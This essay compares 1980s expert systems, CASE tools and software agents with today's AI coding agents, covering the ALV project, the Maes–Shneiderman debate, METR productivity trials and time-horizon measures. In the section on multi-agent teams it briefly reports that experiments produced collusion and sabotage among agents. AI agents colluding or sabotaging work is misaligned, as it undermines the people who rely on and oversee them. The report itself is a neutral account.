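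For example, a physician explaining how to read a blood test may describe what each result means but forget to mention phoning the laboratory when a number looks odd. The rules will then leave out the phone call. The user has to notice the odd number, and if they do, the program will appear to have worked without help. Forsythe's explanation is hard to test, because an engineer can describe almost any such failure as a missing rule. But adding rules afterwards would not help the engineer find the other things the physician forgot to mention.

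Lucy Suchman studied people who had to cope with such gaps. She worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which employed about 200 computer scientists and two anthropologists, according to *Talk with Machines* (Suchman, 2021), the text of a talk she gave in 1986. Xerox had attached an "expert help system" to a large photocopier to guide users, and Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time.

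According to *Plans and Situated Actions*, a University of Cologne summary of the study, the system's designers assumed that the user's purpose would be enough to make sense of her actions. When the machine detected an action, it inferred which plan she was following and used that plan to interpret whatever she did next, so a wrong inference could affect everything that followed.

Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* gives the example of a paper jam. The copier displays an instruction to reload all the pages in their original order, but the user knows that only the last page needs copying again. Following the instruction wastes time, but if she ignores it, the machine may misinterpret her next action as a step in a plan she has abandoned. Either way, she has to work out what has gone wrong, because the machine cannot detect that anything has.

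Suchman (1985) generalized from this in *Plans and Situated Actions*. Cognitive scientists generally held that people act by following plans. She thought that people mostly respond to the situation in front of them, and that plans come out of this activity instead of controlling it. If she was right, a machine given a perfect description of the user's plan would still often misinterpret the user. Although nobody had presented the copier as an agent, and its users knew they were operating a machine, they still had to check more than its designers had allowed for.

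### A vehicle that was meant to drive itself

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did promise independent systems. Its October 1983 plan, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, raised the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* describes how such applications helped Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, sell the programme in Washington. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing research, thought it rather futile to name specific uses for technology that did not exist yet.

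Even in this programme, only one of the three original applications was supposed to act alone. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, describes the Pilot's Associate as an assistant that would help an aircraft commander revise plans, assess threats and watch for faults. The battle management systems would advise naval officers, for instance by monitoring the readiness of the Pacific Fleet. The exception, the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) intended for the army, had to plan a route from stored information, drive it, and change course when its sensors detected an obstacle.

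The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the vehicle's planned speeds. It was to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off-road, it was to reach 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h in 1989. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but computers in 1983 ran only 30 to 40 million. The vision system therefore needed a computer at least 250 times faster and small enough to fit in the vehicle.

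The people who worked on computer vision had expected slower progress. Clint Kelly, who managed the applications, asked them for a reasonable schedule. He considered their answers far too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected strenuously, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that he thought too easy and they thought too hard.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million, in August 1984. It mounted a ten-foot-high fibreglass box on eight wheels and fitted it with a video camera and mostly off-the-shelf computers. About 80 officials watched the first public run, according to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor.

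| Date | What the vehicle did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Followed about a kilometre of fairly straight paved road, using the camera for 86% of the distance | 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Followed straight road and a sharp curve, stopped at a junction, turned round and repeated the course | Required: up to 10 km/h on the straight, 3 km/h on the curve |
| Summer 1987 | Drove across country on a route it had selected from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks | Not given |
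| November 1987 | Followed a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins | 14 km/h on average, 20 km/h at most, 8 km/h around the bins |

No autonomous vehicle had driven itself across country in this way before, but the runs took a lot of preparation. Martin's engineers ran more than 400 tests in two months before a demonstration in June 1986.

Most of the trouble was with vision. The first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Dirt tracked onto the road, asphalt patches and glare from the low autumn sun all caused errors. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* reported that the vehicle confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections.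 Nobody sat at the wheel, but engineers had to keep changing the software to suit the conditions.

Drew McDermott's worst case in 1984 included autonomous vehicles that failed to roll. This vehicle did drive and passed its formal demonstrations, but DARPA still dropped it. A panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project on 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told DARPA that the project was "too much demo-driven". Martin was looking for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next demonstration, although the company was supposed to be testing new ones from the research programme. Researchers also had trouble getting time on the vehicle for their own experiments.

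DARPA ended development and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers used it. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer objected that this one would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left.

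Carnegie Mellon kept developing its own vehicle, Navlab, which it had started partly because researchers could not rely on access to the ALV. The first Navlab, a converted van, moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests. Its successor, built on an army chassis, drove at up to 62 miles an hour (100 km/h) on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely passed over. The Pentagon also started new ground-vehicle projects after 1990, this time with the army's full support. In a report on an anniversary party given by the ALV's manufacturer, FlightGlobal said the vehicle had contributed to the development of modern ground robots.

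DARPA's managers therefore misjudged how independently their systems could work, mainly by expecting too much too soon. By 1987 they had stopped promising that a vision system would be capable of reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993. Roland and Shiman consider the most successful of the original applications to be an assistant, the fleet system at Pearl Harbor, which naval officers tested on real data, telling the developers what to improve. But the navy wanted its system and helped to pay for it, while the army had little interest in the ALV, so comparing the two isn't a clean test of tools against agents.

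### Which mistake cost more?

Outside Strategic Computing, builders were usually more careful. The standard advice was to avoid tasks that needed common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets anyone tell a leaking valve from a spilled bucket. A system that advised a physician needed little of it because the physician supplied it. Bobrow and colleagues warned in 1986 that the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had encouraged unrealistic expectations. They compared those expectations with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

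Doug Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, set out to supply the missing everyday knowledge by writing down an encyclopedia's worth of it. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules without reaching that point. Lenat was right about what expert systems lacked, but he badly underestimated how hard it would be to provide.

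Much of the exaggeration was about the systems' skill. Edward Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a high-performing professional. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Roland and Shiman quote, concluded that to true experts the systems were "little more than sophisticated reminding lists". That seems too harsh on MYCIN and XCON, which did well in tests, but it may be fair to many others. Still, claiming that a program can give advice as good as a doctor's is different from claiming that it can treat patients unsupervised.

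In 1985, Palladian's chairman was already telling customers that a person would check each recommendation. If everyone had accepted this, sales forecasts would probably have been much the same. They would have been far lower if people had known that half of a large system's rules might need changing every year, that only about a third of commercial expert systems would still be thriving after five years, and that CASE tools would support about a tenth of a typical department's work. By this test, people misjudged the systems' cost and reach more than their independence.

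The two mistakes do overlap. The owners of a program that needs a person at every use may still expect it to keep working for years without its builders. Many people at Digital made this mistake about XCON, and buyers of CASE tools made a similar one about the labour of describing a system. In that sense people did overestimate independence. They were roughly right about who would supervise a single consultation or run of the code generator, but they underestimated how many people the program would need over its lifetime.

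### Maes, Shneiderman and the software agents of the 1990s

By the 1990s, designers of ordinary software were arguing about how much a program should do without being asked. Pattie Maes of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

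Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders for length or category, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see all the data also notice things no programmer would have anticipated. When his group plotted 4,700 juvenile court cases, odd lines that looked like a bug turned out to be groups of youths charged with drug possession on the same day.

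Maes wanted programs that learned a user's interests, kept running while the user did something else, and took the initiative. One of her group's agents, Letizia, looked ahead through the links on a web page for topics the user might like. Another, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. Maes thought the web had become too large and changeable for anyone to survey on a screen, and that many of its users had little training. She also pointed out that some jobs are not worth doing yourself even with perfect controls, and gave fixing her own car as an example.

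Shneiderman worried mainly that talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. He also cited experience from cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who could not predict an automatic system tended to switch it off in an emergency. ACM (1997), the computing society that announced the second debate, summarised his side as arguing that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

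An accident at that debate helped Shneiderman's case. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague photographed the event with it, and nearly all the pictures were blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame for not explaining this.

Each side conceded something. Maes said that agents needed good direct-manipulation interfaces rather than replacing them, and that users had to understand an agent and be able to overrule it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point," agreeing that adaptive software could be useful below the surface if the controls stayed predictable. He also pointed out that Firefly, the recommendation company Maes had co-founded, had changed its name from Agents, Inc. and no longer used the word "agents" to describe its system. Maes replied that the system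 still had an agent monitoring people's preferences, and that the agent didn't need a cartoon face.

Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues (1999), including Shneiderman, were still asking in *Agents vs. direct manipulation* which approach suited the web better. Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two, with a program called Lookout that helped people schedule meetings. Most consumer software of the next two decades combined them in some way. Shopping and film sites, for example, offered menus and buttons but also recommended items using an algorithm like Firefly's. This was close to the arrangement Shneiderman had conceded, but it also gave Maes much of what she wanted.

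Shneiderman was wrong about typing requests in plain English. He said in 1997 that it had not been a success, and he could point to several failed products. This view was reasonable until the 2020s, but people now direct coding agents in ordinary sentences and leave them to work, much as Maes hoped. She had limited her own agents to jobs where mistakes did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build one that always did the right thing. Developers have since given agents access to systems where a mistake can do serious harm, and many of them want to see what the program is doing and be able to undo it, as Shneiderman did.

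## Which of the old obstacles still hold back AI coding agents?

Most of the technical obstacles that limited expert systems and CASE tools are much weaker for coding agents. The organisational obstacles have changed less, and some matter more now because agents produce so much code.

| Obstacle | Expert systems and CASE tools | Coding agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss of productivity | By one rule of thumb, half of normal output for six months | Mostly gone in recent company data |
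| Gathering knowledge by hand | Engineers wrote down experts' rules or described whole systems | Much weaker, except for knowledge nobody has written down |
| Brittleness | Performance fell sharply outside a narrow task | Weaker, but failures are hard to predict and easy to miss |
| Links to existing systems | Many tools ran separately from a company's records and programs | Mostly gone in software work |
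| Upkeep | Half of XCON's rules changed every year | Suppliers maintain the agent, but customers still maintain the code |
| Share of the job | CASE tools supported about a tenth of a typical department's work | Larger, but people still decide what to build and review much of the result |

### Acting, testing and correcting

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with a program called a harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The model outputs a request for an action, such as running a test. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record of the conversation, and sends the whole record back to the model, which chooses the next action.

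*AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who wants a web service that lists the ten most requested addresses on a site. The agent writes code to read the server's log and count the requests, adds the web service, and writes and runs tests. If a test fails because a log entry is incomplete, the agent changes the code to allow for such entries and reruns the tests. It repeats this until every test passes.

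XCON and CASE code generators did not correct their own errors. A person had to notice each failure and change the rules or the design, while a coding agent makes many corrections before anyone sees the program.

But the corrections are only as good as the tests, which the agent also wrote in this example. If the developer wanted to exclude visits from search engines but forgot to say so, the agent would count them and the tests would pass, but the list would be wrong.

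### Do developers still lose time at first?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss for each task decided whether they could use it. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude models.

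For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out as follows:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---:|
| Economists' average forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' average forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers thought AI had cut their time by a fifth, but it had added almost that much. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longer and were wrong specifically about the effect of AI, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time a tool saves them. The CASE industry relied heavily on such impressions.

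It is unclear whether a learning curve explains the slowdown. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. But 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and CASE teams supposedly needed six months to get back to normal.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

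METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken.

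*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back from the trial were mostly of this kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains. Their reluctance to work without AI also contrasts with the response to CASE tools, which users often abandoned without complaint. That reluctance is weaker evidence that AI makes developers faster, since those in the first trial liked AI even though it slowed them down.

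*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI at Microsoft. It uses the output of engineers who never tried either agent to estimate what early adopters would have produced without one. From January to April 2026, early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

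The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that the gain disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also repeated their analysis as though the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected for a date before the agents' actual arrival. That makes it less likely that the adopters were already following a different trend.

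The 24% still needs some caution because engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, Microsoft sells one of them, and a person can merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Microsoft's engineers had used AI in their code editors for several years, so they may have done some of their learning before the study began. Even so, a fall in productivity as large as the CASE estimates would probably have shown up in the data.

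Results like these are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. Of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured the time to complete a task, four counted saved changes to the code, and one counted lines. METR's trials and the Microsoft study could therefore both be right, even if the agents had not improved between them.

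### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A company does not need a knowledge engineer to teach a coding agent how to program. The underlying model learned programming languages, common software components and a good deal about ordinary business from its training text, and the agent can read the company's own code and documents.

*Case Studies and Reflections on Agentic Software Engineering* (Yee-King, 2026) describes how Yee-King used OpenAI's Codex agent to rebuild Music Mouse, a 1980s program that turns mouse movements into music. He spent about 20 minutes collecting the manual, a screenshot, a picture of the keyboard shortcuts and a template for the new program. The agent produced a first version in about eight minutes. Yee-King connected it to a simulated synthesizer, tested it, and asked for changes to the notes and the display. After about 50 minutes he had what seemed to be a reasonable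 version of the main functions.

This was one small program, and its user judged the result himself. But nobody had to turn the manual into rules. Yee-King did the later part of a knowledge engineer's job, running test cases and explaining what was wrong.

Music Mouse had a manual because it had once been on sale, but much of what people know about a company's software is never written down. For example, a program may contain an odd-looking check because one customer sends dates in the wrong order. A developer who remembers the customer will leave the check alone, but an agent may remove it. The developers in METR's first trial reported that AI failed to use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

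Developers can write such facts into an instruction file for the agent. This is a kind of knowledge engineering, but it takes much less work than the old kind because developers can use ordinary English and record only what the agent would otherwise get wrong. But they still have to know what to record. Experts in the 1980s often remembered a rule only when they saw a result that broke it, and there is no reason to think programmers are different.

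### How long a task can an agent finish?

Expert systems were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on when their rules didn't cover a case. Coding agents can attempt almost any software task, so it is more useful to ask how often they succeed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

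OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) noted in January that its revised task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. These tasks therefore can't show how much the models released since then have improved.

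Higher reliability means much shorter tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing the business professor Ethan Mollick, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's curves are logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. If a model had that 80% horizon and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its curve would give:

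| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately, because a few broken tasks could change the result. But the calculation shows why the same model can seem able to do two days' work or only a few minutes' work, depending on how serious a failure would be.

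An agent's failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at each task would complete about half of the full set, but unlimited attempts would complete only about two-thirds. This is a milder form of the old brittleness, since the agent can reliably complete one task but always fail another that takes a person just as long.

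METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. The people who set the human times were mostly new to the material, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code.

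FrontierCode 2.0 is a stricter benchmark that tests whether open-source maintainers would accept a model's code. According to *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November at its highest computing setting, up from 32.4% for the previous version. That is rapid progress, but about half the work is still unacceptable.

Better test scores may not lead to more finished work either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. It also notes that most field experiments compare developers with AI to developers without it, so they show little about the benefit of moving to a better model. If people mainly give agents tasks that an older model could already handle, a higher score will change little until they delegate harder ones.

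### When a computer can check the result

Agents have completed very large jobs in fields where a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language whose software checks proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

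*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general-purpose tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. The larger team was not necessarily more efficient. If the first team had 50 agents working throughout, it used about 13,000 agent-hours, while 1,000 agents working for 30 hours would use 30,000.

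Such large teams can work on one proof because Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. To trust the result, a mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is Fermat's, not read all 13 million lines. That statement fits on one line, but few businesses can state what they want from a payroll system so briefly.

Teams of agents do less well without a clear division of work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with well-defined requests and results. They have more trouble working as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The company's experiments also produced collusion and sabotage. Dividing a proof into separate theorems avoids many of these problems, because the agents can agree on what each part must establish.

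Commercial games offer a similar advantage to hobbyists who recover their source code through decompilation, which means working backwards from the finished program. In "matching" decompilation, the recovered code has to produce the same machine instructions as the original, so a computer can compare the two. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decompiling a moderately large game used to take several volunteers years. In October the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, decided to close it because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down.

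VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that the site's administrator, known as Encounter, said AI could speed up decompilation significantly with the right guidance, human input and code reviews. But while volunteers worked on the original code, other people used AI to rush out what Encounter called a "half-baked, barely-functional port", a version that runs on a different machine. A port has no original to match on the new machine, so someone has to play it to find out whether it works properly. The article also reports complaints about "bad actors" abusing open-source projects.

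For most business software, someone first has to build a way to check the agent's work. Di Santi had an AI agent write the same access-control program ten times from one fixed description, each time without seeing its earlier attempts. All ten versions passed the tests, which included 1,000 randomly generated requests. But the tests compared their answers with those of a separate program that already applied the rules correctly. Writing such a reference program is practical for a small, precise set of rules, though for a new product it could take about as much work as writing the product.

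Di Santi lists incomplete descriptions and unnoticed errors as the main problems with generating software this way. CASE developers also had to deal with incomplete descriptions, and consistency checks could not solve that problem. Agents can help people discover what they want by asking questions and quickly producing a working version, but only the customer can say whether the result is right.

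### Working with old software, and keeping agents working

CASE tools were mostly for new systems, although many departments spent much more time maintaining old ones. Coding agents can start with the existing files and use the same compilers, test programs and commands as the programmers, so they have little need for special connections or a central repository. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is the developer's own account of its product, but the work it describes, moving old programs to new systems, is work for which INPUT's respondents rarely used CASE.

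Wang and colleagues point out that coding agents still rely on compilers and debuggers made for people. When a program fails to build, the error message may not show which of an agent's many earlier changes caused the problem. They also want agents to work better in languages less popular than Python. These limits make agents slower or less reliable in some settings, but a company can still use them without replacing its other software.

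Agents need constant upkeep, most of which falls to their suppliers. Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied five open-source harnesses and found between 1.5 and 18 new releases a week. About 30% of the changes fixed faults. The researchers then tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 software tasks with the same model. Later releases did not fix statistically significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as much computing.

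Each task was worth two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. There is stronger evidence that the amount of computing increased, and customers usually pay for that. The project's automatic checks did not catch any of the declines in quality that the researchers documented. A company's coding agent may therefore behave differently after an overnight update.

Maintaining the agent itself is still far more economical than maintenance was in the 1980s, because thousands of customers share the cost of one harness, as they do with a modern product configurator. The saving is less certain for the code that agents write. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A team that understands less of its own program will depend more on the agent when something breaks. Gill found that many expert systems lapsed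 after their developers left, and a company could have a similar problem with code that none of its employees ever fully understood.

Agents may be able to do that maintenance themselves. An agent that can rebuild Music Mouse from a manual can help explain unfamiliar code, and better models may repair code that earlier ones wrote. The Microsoft data cover only 16 weeks, which is too short to show whether extra code becomes a burden after several years.

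### Who reviews the extra code?

The technology writer Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. By the formula used earlier for CASE, doubling the speed of that part would speed up the whole job by 14% to 21%, and making it instant would speed up the job by 33% to 54%. Agents can do better because they also write tests, find faults and produce documentation. If they doubled the speed of 70% of the work, for example, the whole job would go 54% faster.

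Review is harder to speed up when a person has to do it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites evidence that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours reviewing other people's code. Suppose a developer spends five hours of a 40-hour week on review. If colleagues submit 24% more changes of the same size and difficulty, review will take 6.2 hours, or ten if they submit twice as many. This fits the review bottleneck Chen and Stratton found.

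Monperrus wants agents to replace human reviewers for most code changes, leaving people to handle risky work, new designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable. He argues that people were never especially good at reviewing code. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly suggested minor improvements and rarely caught deep faults in a program's logic. An agent can read all the surrounding code, run the tests and suggest a fix at any hour.

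Monperrus's strongest point is that human review weakens as code written by agents queues up for approval. Reviewers have less time for each change, and eventually they approve whatever looks plausible. The company then pays for human review without getting much protection from it. But agents would not necessarily catch the faults people miss. If similar models write and review the code, they may overlook the same mistakes. Monperrus sensibly recommends using several independent agents and training them to admit uncertainty, but his paper includes no new experiment to show how well this works.

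Even if Monperrus is right, people would still have to specify what they want. He expects developers to spend more time on this and on judging finished systems. INPUT described a similar future for CASE in 1988. Agents make that future more realistic because they accept incomplete descriptions in plain English, but this also means a vague request can become a finished program before anyone notices what is missing.

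### Does AI amplify what an organisation already does?

In 2025, Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software teams about how they work and how well they deliver, described AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Jones had called CASE a benefit multiplier in 1991, and Guinan and colleagues thought it helped well-organised teams and made disorganised ones more chaotic.

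*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that most people in DORA's 2024 survey expected AI to make individuals more productive, while organisations' delivery speed and stability were both getting worse. According to Dubach, DORA later linked AI adoption with faster delivery but also with greater instability, meaning that more releases cause problems or need urgent repairs. The change in speed is consistent with the improvement in the tools, but the continuing instability suggests that testing and review have not kept up.

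Neither result really tests the amplifier theory, because an average across all teams could show faster delivery and more faults even if every team changed in the same way. To test it, researchers would have to sort teams by quality before they adopted AI and then see whether the gap between the better and worse teams widened. Guinan and colleagues tried something similar for CASE, without a clear result.

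Evidence about individuals gives the theory little support. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 26% on average. Most of the gains went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. At Microsoft, both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. If AI helps weaker programmers most, it narrows the gap between programmers, although it could still widen the gap between companies with good and bad testing.

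Getting people to use the tools is less of a problem than it was with CASE. Unlike ChemCo's developers, engineers at Microsoft could try an agent on their own work without waiting for other departments to agree on shared data. Their odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it, though this may be partly because similar people work together. The organisational difficulty now comes later, when the engineers' extra code reaches reviewers, testers and customers.

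### What do counts of AI-written code measure?

In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub at about 4%. That figure covers a single product, so it is not directly comparable with agents' share of pull requests in September, which was more than 40%. Together with the Microsoft study, the two figures show that agents have become a much more established part of ordinary software work than CASE tools ever were.

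AI companies also announce what share of their own code AI writes. This figure measures only who wrote the code, not who decided what to build, how many attempts people rejected, or how long they spent checking the rest. If coding was 30% of the work at a company and AI wrote every line, people could still be doing the other 70%. By 1991, IEF generated all the COBOL in an application from a model that developers had built, so by this measure it had already automated programming.

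The share of code written by AI can also rise without replacing any human work. Some engineers surveyed at Microsoft said they now took on jobs they would previously have skipped, such as splitting up a huge test project. This work may be valuable, but the code it adds doesn't save anyone the time of writing it by hand.

Figures for programmers' jobs have different problems. Koebler reports that opportunities are disappearing for developers and small software companies, and that people can now make mostly functional copies of expensive programs such as Microsoft Office. His evidence on jobs consists of online discussions and an interview, so it shows that people are worried but not how many have lost work. Official job counts are broader but, as in the 1990s, they depend on job titles. If developers become managers of agents, the count of programmers could fall even if just as many people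 make software for a living. A count of everyone in the industry would avoid that problem, but it could still fall because of lower demand or tighter budgets. To separate those causes from AI, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted agents at different times.

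## How far can past cycles guide forecasts about AI agents?

People who doubt forecasts about AI agents often appeal to the 1980s. Spelled out, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Forecasters expected expert systems and CASE tools to take over a large share of skilled work.
2. Both took over much less.
3. AI agents resemble them in the ways that caused the shortfall.
4. So forecasts that agents will take over a large share of skilled work are probably too high as well.

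The historical record supports the claims about the 1980s fairly well, but the claim that agents resemble expert systems and CASE tools is much weaker. Nobody has to write an agent's rules by hand, its supplier maintains it, and it can work on a company's existing code. Unwritten knowledge, vague requirements and slow review are still obstacles, though. Past cycles therefore give more reason to doubt forecasts of how much finished software companies will get from agents than forecasts of what agents will be able to do.

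IRD's forecast for the AI market in 1993 was about nine times too high. This error is evidence about forecasts, not about agents, and it justifies lowering today's figures only if today's forecasters make the same kind of mistake. If they have already lowered their figures because of the 1980s, a reader who lowers them again will get an estimate that is too low.

### Three ways for a boom to end

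In his review of the expert-system boom, Senator also compares it with the boom in large language models. He thinks a boom can end in one of three ways:

- **Disillusionment:** expectations prove unrealistic, companies close their pilot projects, and money for research dries up. Senator thinks this happened to expert systems.
- **Realism:** the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and they use it as one part of larger systems.
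- **Explosion:** the boom turns out to be justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did.

Senator considers slow deflation far more likely than the extremes for language models, though he admits this is partly a hope. He doesn't rule out an explosion.

Much of Senator's evidence is about the size of the two booms. At the first conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in 1980, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The number of titles mentioning large language models rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, while estimates for the expert-system boom are typically around $1 billion for 1985. Senator also cites the share of organisations that use AI in at least one function (78%) and an MIT project's estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were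 failing.

These figures show that the present boom is much bigger, but not how it will end. Paper titles follow whatever researchers find exciting, whether or not it proves useful. The 78% figure has the same weakness as the old CASE surveys, since it doesn't show how much of the work involves AI. Senator doesn't explain what counted as a failing pilot. Early pilots of a technology that later succeeds can also fail while companies find out what it is good for.

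Senator's own account includes two differences that weaken the precedent. First, language models learn from text on the internet, which avoids most of the work of gathering knowledge by hand, which he considers the major cost of an expert system. Second, cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the specialised Lisp machines, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies and are part of ordinary computing infrastructure.

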